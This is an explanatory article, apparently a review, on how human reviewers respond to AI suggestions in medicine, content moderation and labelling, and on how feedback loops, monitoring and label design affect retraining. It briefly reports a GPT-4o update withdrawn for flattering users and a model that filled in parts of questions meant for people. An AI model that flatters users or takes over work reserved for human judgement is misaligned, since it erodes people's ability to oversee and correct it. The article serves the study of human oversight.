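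The drop is large enough to matter, but something other than the tool may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different kinds of patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know how long the doctors had spent looking.

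Detection was also fairly low when the tool was on, at 25.3%. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas with or without the tool, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The records don't show which, because a missed adenoma looks the same in them as one that never existed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as would be expected if that rate was high partly by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, did not change.

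Newer research has not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study counted patients in whom a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

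| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group did reliably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the study had too few colonoscopies to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have masked a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

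The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years. The doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who started with high detection rates improved. The research team included developers of the AI tool, so independent replication would help.

Overall, the evidence that AI erodes doctors' skill in colonoscopy is weak. Losing skill is also different from learning a model's errors. People in the tissue-sample experiments repeated the AI's particular mistake after the AI was removed, but the colonoscopy studies don't show whether doctors missed the same kinds of growth as the tool. If they did, that would do more damage in a feedback loop than a general loss of skill.

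A hospital also has to weigh any loss of skill against what the tool adds. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen US veterans' facilities that received AI tools with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the tools and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Even if the doctors' unaided skill declined, they found more adenomas overall while the tool was available. The researchers say the tool's effect on skill is still unknown.

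### What doctors changed in AI drafts

Reviewers of written drafts leave a more useful record, because a hospital can compare what the model wrote with what the doctor signed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that made this comparison at a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either a standard discharge document or one that a language model had drafted and a doctor had checked. They analysed 117 of the documents, 58 of which began as AI drafts.

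Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not approving everything at a glance. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the child's record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either looks natural in a finished sentence.

The counts are small, but doctors in their normal work, like the people who checked emissions figures, seem to catch invented details more often than plausible mistakes. If the hospital trained its next model on the documents the doctors signed, the training data would include 16 of the 22 wrong expansions as correct examples.

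The researchers rated none of the errors left in the final records as having serious consequences, and families understood the AI-drafted documents about as well as the standard ones. The trial took place at only one hospital and covered the model's effect on the signed document, not what a later model would learn from it.

Yesil rightly warns that the amount of editing is a poor measure of safety. A manager who saw that doctors had changed 83% of drafts might conclude that review was working well, even though the doctors had left most of the wrong expansions in place.

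### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish mammography trial partly avoids the selective labels problem by tracking cancers diagnosed between screenings. If screening misses a breast cancer, the woman may develop symptoms and get a diagnosis before her next appointment. These cases, called interval cancers, reveal some of the mistakes that screening records alone would not show.

The trial involved 105,934 women, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the AI group, a commercial system first scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. It therefore influenced which areas they examined and how many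 radiologists read each woman's images.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) gives the trial's final results, published in January. Over two years, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, as Particle News reports. News coverage described this as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, however, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was at least acceptably close to the standard method, and it found that it was. An earlier analysis cited by ecancer found that radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do with AI support.

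Screening caught 81% of the cancers in the AI group, compared with 74% in the other group. Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a p-value of 0.031 for this difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the share caught can rise even if screening misses just as many dangerous cancers. Suppose standard screening finds 74 cancers and another 26 appear later. If AI helps radiologists find an additional 30 slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and the same 26 appear later, the share caught rises to 104 out of 130, or 80%. Some of the extra cancers found in the trial may have been of this kind, though others were probably worth finding early.

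The results are good evidence that automation bias doesn't necessarily make people who use AI perform worse than people who don't. If radiologists had often dismissed cancers because the system gave them a low score, interval cancers should have become more common. But the trial doesn't show how often individual radiologists followed wrong scores, because it measured the combined performance of people and AI. It also didn't test the effect of retraining the system on the radiologists' decisions.

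### An AI checker in Nairobi

At a group of clinics in and around Nairobi, a model checks people's work, the reverse of most of the systems described so far. Clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, type their notes into the medical record, and a tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her identify a heart defect in a baby who would otherwise have gone home.

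In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether such cases lead to better health overall. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The tool therefore probably did little harm and may have done some good.

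The officers' notes improved more clearly. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes when the officer had the tool. But the experts judged notes that officers had finished with the AI's help, so the notes may have improved more than the care. For example, officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as those without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits at the same group of clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Staff of OpenAI and the clinics took part in that study.

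The experts also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. They rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28% of cases. Failing to follow good advice seems to have been a bigger problem in these clinics than accepting bad advice. But with only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts, the trial provides little evidence about how officers respond to bad advice.

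The 28% also calls for some caution, because the experts had to read each alert to judge whether an officer was right to ignore it, and this may have biased them towards agreeing with the alert. This is the problem of model-influenced labels, except that here the labels are used to evaluate the reviewers instead of the model.

### Oversight after launch

Most organisations would find a harmful loop only if they kept checking a system after it went live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of AI systems in clinical use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in developing and testing the system, but none of the studies reported a formal way for doctors to oversee it after launch. The article's title overstates this finding, because a hospital may monitor a system without reporting that in a paper. Still, the lack of reporting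 is worrying, and it makes any loop in those systems difficult to study from outside.

Researchers have not agreed on how to do this monitoring either. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject, a third of them simulations and another third opinion papers or narrative reviews. The review *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the harms that researchers still need to learn to measure alongside a system's performance.

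Research on people working with AI has also mostly looked at short-term results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that about 86% reported benefits. But most measured task performance over a period too short to reveal a feedback loop that takes a year to develop. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions used patients' clinical outcomes to judge success.

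Some organisations track how people respond to a model. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she compares how often radiologists accept an AI tool's results with how often the tool is right. If a radiologist accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate, someone talks to her. The comparison makes sense, since at least four of those 99 results must be wrong. But a radiologist could accept all five wrong results and reject five right ones, and her acceptance rate would still match the tool's accuracy.

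### Has anyone seen the full cycle?

No published study has shown a deployed system getting worse through the full cycle of suggestion, review and retraining. Each study of a system in use provides only part of the evidence needed to show this.

| System | How reviewers responded to wrong suggestions | Reviewers' judgement without the AI | Mistakes that reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare hotline | Observed | Observed before launch | Unknown for calls that screeners turned down |
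| Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway | Not measured | Observed before and after use of the AI | Unknown |
| Discharge summaries | Observed | Not measured for the AI-drafted cases | Observed |
| Mammography in Sweden | Not measured separately | Observed in a comparison group | Partly known from interval cancers |
| Nairobi clinics | Observed for a few unsafe alerts | Observed in a comparison group | Partly known from 14 days of follow-up |

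None of these studies followed a model retrained on its reviewers' decisions. Any claim that such a model would repeat or enlarge the reviewers' mistakes is an inference from simulations and studies of training. In some cases, the mistakes could not directly affect the model during the study. The Norwegian doctors used one version of their software throughout, and the Nairobi tool ran on one release of GPT-4o.

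The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users is the closest case to a full feedback loop with a bad result, but the company never isolated the effect of users' ratings. The models in Google's video moderation system also learned from their reviewers, and they improved. Few researchers have studied systems that learn from their reviewers, so the lack of a documented failure is only weak evidence that such loops are harmless.

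## Trials of changes to what reviewers see and when

An organisation can try to interrupt a feedback loop by changing what reviewers see and when. It can have them answer before they see the model's suggestion, warn them about the model's mistakes, show them where the model is unsure, or give them evidence instead of a verdict. Researchers have tested all of these changes by measuring people's answers, but none retrained a model on those answers. The trials therefore show how many mistakes get past reviewers, not what happens over many rounds of retraining.

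### Making reviewers think first

According to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people rarely examine each AI suggestion and its explanation. Instead they form a general view of how good the AI is and act on that. Cognitive forcing uses an interface that makes people do some thinking of their own, which should lead them to judge each suggestion on its merits.

The experiment involved 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before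 they saw the suggestion, depending on the design.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points when they appeared immediately, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of those points. But it did not raise overall accuracy across the meals. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, so participants seem to have become warier of good suggestions too. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the results give no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

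Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The conflict between popularity and performance was clearer across individuals. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. This held for the complete task, which required getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, but on the ingredient alone the two groups gained about the same amount (21 and 17 points).

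Later results are mixed. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive influence. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations.

### An AI that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested having participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, with an AI that got worse as they used it. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors, although all 48 are described as physicians.

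Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. But it correctly classified 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed pictures of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

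Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. After the AI began to fail, they were more accurate than it was, so they were rejecting some of its bad advice. But they were less accurate than the initial answers another group gave before seeing the AI's advice, which suggests they would have done better without the AI.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

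Answering first did not help. In the last block, people who answered first ended up with 52% of the sounds right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The pattern across the four blocks was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the last block had only 24 people per group and ten sounds each, and its gap narrowly misses significance in a simple test on the reported averages, so it could still be due to chance. The trial is better evidence that answering first fails to protect people than that it harms them.

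It is still surprising that people gave up correct answers they had just worked out themselves, but a loss of confidence may help explain it. The accuracy of their first answers stayed steady, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. If so, having people answer first could backfire, because it makes every disagreement obvious.

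The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Participants also knew little about each patient beyond age group, sex and where on the body the sound was recorded. Fuller clinical information might have exposed some of the mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor for malfunctions centrally, which seems sensible because one doctor sees only a small sample of a system's answers.

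### Copying an answer and learning a habit

A reviewer who answers before seeing the model's answer can't copy it and should be less anchored by it. But she sees it a moment later and can still learn from it, as people learn from flashcards by guessing and then checking the answer. In the faces experiment, participants answered first every time, and their first answers still drifted towards the network's bias.

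The heart-sound trial is only weak evidence against this. The participants' first answers did not get less accurate, but the AI's mistakes had no consistent direction. The last block, for example, contained five false alarms and five missed abnormalities. In the experiment with moving dots, people learned little from random mistakes and much more from consistent ones. A fairer test would use an AI that always misread the same kind of murmur, and would preferably last months instead of covering only 40 sounds.

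None of these experiments tested whether answering first changes how far people drift. If the flashcard comparison is right, delaying the model's answer would do little to prevent drift. An organisation would instead have to withhold the answer altogether for some cases, or make the model's consistent errors easier to recognise.

### Warnings about AI error

A warning is easy to add and might make people check suggestions more carefully. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments in 2026, using the tissue-sample task in which a simulated AI always misclassified one kind of sample. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct. The warning in the other two experiments was only that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased.

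The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Message | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | None | 35% | 24% |
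| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, stating the error rate worked better than saying nothing, mainly in the second half of the phase with the AI. People who got no warning followed the AI more and more, while those told that it was wrong 20% of the time stayed cautious. Those told that it was correct 80% of the time fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. The warnings did not make people noticeably worse on the samples that the AI classified correctly.

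The general warning worked in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. The two experiments used nearly the same procedure, so the true effect is probably smaller than the one measured in the second.

It is harder to judge whether the benefit lasted. In all three experiments, after the AI was switched off, people who had read about its errors repeated its mistake 9 to 14 points less often than people who had not. Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced the bias that remained after people stopped using the AI, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while the unwarned group did. That comparison is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The similar reduction across all three experiments is more persuasive. But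 as in their earlier experiments, the researchers did not test people again later.

Warnings also failed to stop participants from carrying the AI's error over to new cases. When they judged samples split evenly between dark and light cells, those who had been warned leaned towards the error about as much as those who had not. This matters for retraining because labels influenced by the AI's error are hardest to spot in borderline cases.

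The task was easy enough that people could check the AI at a glance once they had a reason to. A warning can't help a moderator who can't tell which suggestions are wrong, and it may also make her distrust a good model. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read a warning about bias became less likely to trust a fair model.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a test with 400 people that compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words for which the model's confidence was low, and advice that hinted at an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants grew more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

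### Showing where the model is unsure

Reviewers with limited time should spend it on the suggestions most likely to be wrong. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* tested a way to direct them to those suggestions. 120 people corrected boxes that a model had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes. Half of them saw each box coloured on a scale from blue, for low model uncertainty about its edges, to red, for high uncertainty.

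The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, meaning the area the two boxes shared as a percentage of the total area they covered. The model's own boxes scored 86.9%. People who reviewed them without the colours raised the score to 88.3%, and people with the colours raised it to 89.0%. The colours added only 0.7 percentage points, but this made the improvement from human review about 50% larger. People with the colours were also 7% faster, though the evidence for this is weaker and depends on the statistical test used.

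The benefit came mostly from the harder images. With colours, people mainly adjusted the doubtful boxes and left alone those that were already good, which was the reverse of what they did without colours.

Reviewers may assume that anything in blue is correct. Those who saw the colours edited the blue boxes less often than the other group, which is efficient only if the model's confidence is low where it makes mistakes. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose a moderation model has high confidence on 900 posts and low confidence on 100. It makes 20 mistakes on the high-confidence posts and 40 on the low-confidence ones. A moderator without cues catches half the mistakes in each group. With cues, she catches 80% of the mistakes in the low-confidence posts but only 25% of those in the high-confidence posts.

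| | Mistakes missed without cues | Mistakes missed with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 30 | 23 |
| Month when new slang raises the confident mistakes from 20 to 60 | 50 | 53 |

The cues help in a normal month and do slight harm in the other. Even in the normal month, the reviewer misses 15 of the model's confident mistakes instead of 10, and retraining would then reinforce those mistakes.

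The study proposes still requiring reviewers to inspect some confident predictions, for example by regularly asking them to review a few blue boxes explicitly. A company could also track how often reviewers correct such boxes, since a change in that rate might be a sign that the model's confidence has become unreliable.

The score covered only objects the model had already boxed, so the experiment can't show whether people overlooked objects the model had missed. The researchers expect better labels to produce a better model with more useful cues, creating a beneficial feedback loop, but they did not retrain the model to test this. They acknowledge that a poorly trained first model could direct reviewers to the wrong places.

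### Evidence in place of verdicts

Showing a reviewer only the material she needs to reach her own verdict could save her time without telling her what to think. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on a real labelling task, in which reviewers decided whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate.

The researchers' AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed. On 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the sentences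 it was confident about and gave people the rest.

They then tested which parts of the AI's work to show those people, with a separate group of about 70 raters for each version. Only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, raters with the evidence were right 64.0% of the time and those without help 61.5%, a difference well within chance.

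Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than unaided ones, even though the interface had warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken. The two effects roughly cancelled out. A quotation is quick to compare with a sentence, which fits the view that people check more when checking is easy, but a verdict gives them a reason to stop.

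A model that shows raters only evidence still influences them, because it chooses what to quote. If it misses a source that contradicts a claim, the rater may not look for one either. Jain and colleagues also point out that a wrong verdict can rest on good evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when the quotations themselves mislead.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority votes of raters who saw evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But the unaided votes came from an earlier experiment, and the raters had time to practise after it. In a later round, unaided raters and the AI together reached 90.3% with fewer votes per sentence, so practice may explain part of the gain.

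### Arguments for competing answers

If one persuasive explanation makes people accept an answer too readily, an opposing argument might counteract that. In AI debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single model that argues for one answer, whether or not it is right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

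The rise is partly due to participants' low initial accuracy of 41%. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic, and guessing the second time would have raised accuracy to 50%. The difference in final accuracy between the two formats was 9 points, smaller than the 16-point rise. The paper also describes the benefit as carrying over to related questions, but the change there (from 50.6% to 58.4%) had a p-value of 1.0, so there is no real evidence of this benefit.

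*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, had a similar result. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consulting a single adviser. In the fact-checking study, however, opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, and raters who saw them did worse than those who saw plain evidence. Carro and colleagues also describe earlier results as mixed. Debate has worked best when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

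Offering several answers can also backfire. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on eight sets of questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Some raters worked alone, while others saw a model's three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the group's verdict.

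The groups' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People would have corrected the model on about 7% of all questions, down from 12.7%. The raters' errors had become more correlated with the model's. The raters only had to recognise the right answer, not think of it. Yet on the questions about lying, when the model's top choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, they picked the right one just 11% of the time.

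Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the rater groups may explain part of the drop. A second kind of help, in which a model split each question into smaller ones, had a similar result. The model was supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but on one set of questions it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

The debates had an advantage over the lists of answers because the researchers made sure one side always defended the truth. A moderation model that generates cases for both "abusive" and "acceptable" would share that advantage, since one of the two must be right, but a model that proposes three diagnoses might not include the correct one.

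### How the effects compare

Several of the trials report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, which allows a rough comparison.

| Change | Study | Compared with | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues | Suggestion shown at once | 8% → 27% | About 72% → 67% |
| "20% wrong" message | Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | No message | 71% → 87% | No clear change |
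| General warning | Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | No message | 65% → 68% | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | No help | 62% → 64% | 71% → 79% |
| Three answers with rationales | Shi and colleagues | No help | 37% → 21% | Up 7 points |

Cognitive forcing and warnings seem to help most when the AI is wrong, but they were compared with interfaces that had already misled people, which left more room for improvement. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse than those without AI on cases the AI got wrong (27% against 49%). Raters who saw only evidence did at least as well as those working alone, whether the AI was right or wrong.

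The table omits the coloured boxes because the colours affected how well the boxes fitted the objects. They improved the fit by 0.4 standard deviations, measured against the variation between people. Cognitive forcing improved people's choice of ingredient by 0.66 when the AI was wrong, but by only 0.03 over all the meals. A company that wants better labels overall would probably gain more from the colours, but one that mainly wants to keep its model's mistakes out of its training data has more reason to consider forcing.

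### Training and practice

The fact-checking study contains some of the best evidence that reviewers improve with practice. Unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, though some of that gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Seeing evidence had improved earlier raters' accuracy by about as much when the AI was right.

Practice also changed which kinds of help worked. For the experienced raters, search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence significantly lowered their accuracy. These raters now made more correct judgements, so there were more that the AI could lead them to change. A design that a company tested on new reviewers could therefore be lowering their accuracy a few months later.

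There is less evidence that teaching people about bias helps. Lessons on automation errors helped Skitka's students with one kind of mistake but not the other, and the physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite a 20-hour course. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did. Practising the task may be more useful than learning about bias, because it gives the reviewer her own answer to compare with the model's.

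### Limits on workload

Most trials last less than an hour, but reviewers work all day. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose changes to the job as well as the interface. They suggest enforced breaks, shorter shifts on high-stakes work, and alternating between doing a task with AI and without it. They would also let software check whatever needs no human judgement, and have an AI agent present a finished block of work for review instead of asking for approval at every step.

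The list also includes several kinds of friction at the moment of decision, such as asking a reviewer "what evidence would change your mind?" before they approve something important. Other items concern incentives. A person who benefits from an output should not approve it, and a company that wants reviewers to look closely should not reward them for volume.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. For example, a moderator who knows the company times her reviews could wait before clicking.

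This position paper reports no trial of these measures. Its strongest argument for breaks and rotation is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired. In the heart-sound trial, most participants did not notice even a complete failure of the AI, so a safeguard that relies on reviewers to notice and report problems is unlikely to be enough.

A company can also reduce the number of suggestions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of the decisions or only some of them. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice, so the advice was no better in one group than in the other.

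People who considered themselves knowledgeable found the selective AI less burdensome and accepted more of its advice. With the AI that always gave advice, their acceptance declined as the task went on, even though the advice was always sound. People who thought they knew little tended to accept less of the selective AI's advice, perhaps because it left them without advice on decisions they found hard.

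That result is encouraging for a company whose experts ignore good suggestions, but less clearly so for one whose reviewers approve bad ones. The AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, so accepting more of its advice could only help. If it had made mistakes, the experts might have accepted more of those too.

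## Changes to how reviewed outputs are collected and reused

Even with the best screen designs in those trials, reviewers let many of the model's mistakes through. An organisation can also change which labels it collects, what it records about them and how much each one counts in retraining.

### Labels from people who never see the suggestion

Each month, the moderation company could randomly select 500 of the 10,000 posts it reviews and have moderators label them without seeing the model's suggestion. The model's suggestions then can't influence the labels for those posts. This also supplies the fresh labels that stopped the runaway case in the illustrative model.

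The company can use the same sample to measure the model's influence. Suppose moderators call 10% of the unaided posts abusive and 13% of the rest. The company picks the unaided posts at random, so the model's suggestions are the most likely cause of the gap. A sample of 500 is barely large enough to detect a gap of three percentage points. The company would have to pool about eight months of samples to detect a gap of one point.

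The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If the company sent people only the posts the model scored with low confidence, it would rarely find mistakes the model made with high confidence, and if it sent only flagged posts, it would never find abusive posts the model missed. But when one post in 100 is abusive, a random sample of 500 contains only about five abusive posts. The company can find more by sampling, say, one in ten flagged posts and one in 100 unflagged ones, as long as it counts each sampled flagged post as ten posts and each sampled unflagged post as 100.

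The main drawback of collecting unaided labels is that reviewers lose the model's help. If the model is better than they are, unaided labels may be worse than assisted ones, and a hospital that withheld a useful alert could harm a patient. It would be safer for a second doctor to read the case later without the alert. Hiding the suggestion also doesn't undo what reviewers have already learned from the model, as the faces experiment showed. Some of the unaided labels should therefore come from people who have never worked with the model, which means training and paying extra staff.

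### A test set the model has not influenced

Engineers should set aside some unaided labels for testing and never train on them. This lets the company see whether the model is getting worse, though it doesn't interrupt the feedback loop. Labels the model has influenced can't be used for this because they inflate its score. The engineers of Google's video moderation system tested their models on unaided labels.

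A test set needs new posts from time to time. Slang changes, so last year's posts are a poor guide to how the model handles this month's. Also, if engineers choose among dozens of candidate models by their scores on one test set, they will partly be choosing the luckiest. Several people should label each post, because a wrong label counts against a model that gets the post right. Ideally, they would not be the people whose labels trained the model, since a model can score well by copying its labellers' habits on borderline cases.

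### Recording how each label came about

A company can record each label's provenance, meaning what the model suggested, which version suggested it, and whether the reviewer accepted the suggestion, edited it or started from scratch. Storing this record costs little, but engineers can't reconstruct it if the labelling tool never saved it.

Recording a label's provenance doesn't change the loop unless someone uses the record. The obvious use is to give accepted labels less weight in retraining, or to leave them out, because the model's own mistakes re-enter training through them. However, leaving them out can badly skew the training data. Suppose the model flags 100 posts that contain a certain word, and 80 of them are abusive. Moderators approve those 80 flags and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and overturn the other 12. Without the accepted labels, only the 12 overturned posts remain, all labeled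 as not abusive.

| How the 88 approved flags count | "Abusive" share of the training weight for this word |
|---|---|
| In full | 88% |
| As half a label each | 79% |
| Not at all | 0% |

If the company excludes approved flags from the training data, the only posts left with this word are the 12 that moderators marked acceptable. The next model would learn that the word is harmless and miss most of the abuse. Counting each approved flag as half a label would bring the share of posts labeled abusive close to the true 80%. The company could also train the model to treat each approved flag as 91% likely to be abusive, because 80 of the 88 posts with approved flags are abusive.

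Both fixes depend on knowing how many wrong flags moderators catch, and the right weight for one kind of post may be wrong for another. Neither fix identifies the 8 wrong labels. An "edited" label isn't fully independent of the model either, because of anchoring.

### Planting known mistakes

A company can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting some, called seeded errors. It takes posts whose correct labels it already knows, attaches incorrect suggested labels, and mixes the posts into the ordinary queue. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

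Suppose the company plants 100 wrong suggestions and moderators catch 70. The standard error of this 70% catch rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. The company would need to plant about 400 wrong suggestions to halve the width of that range.

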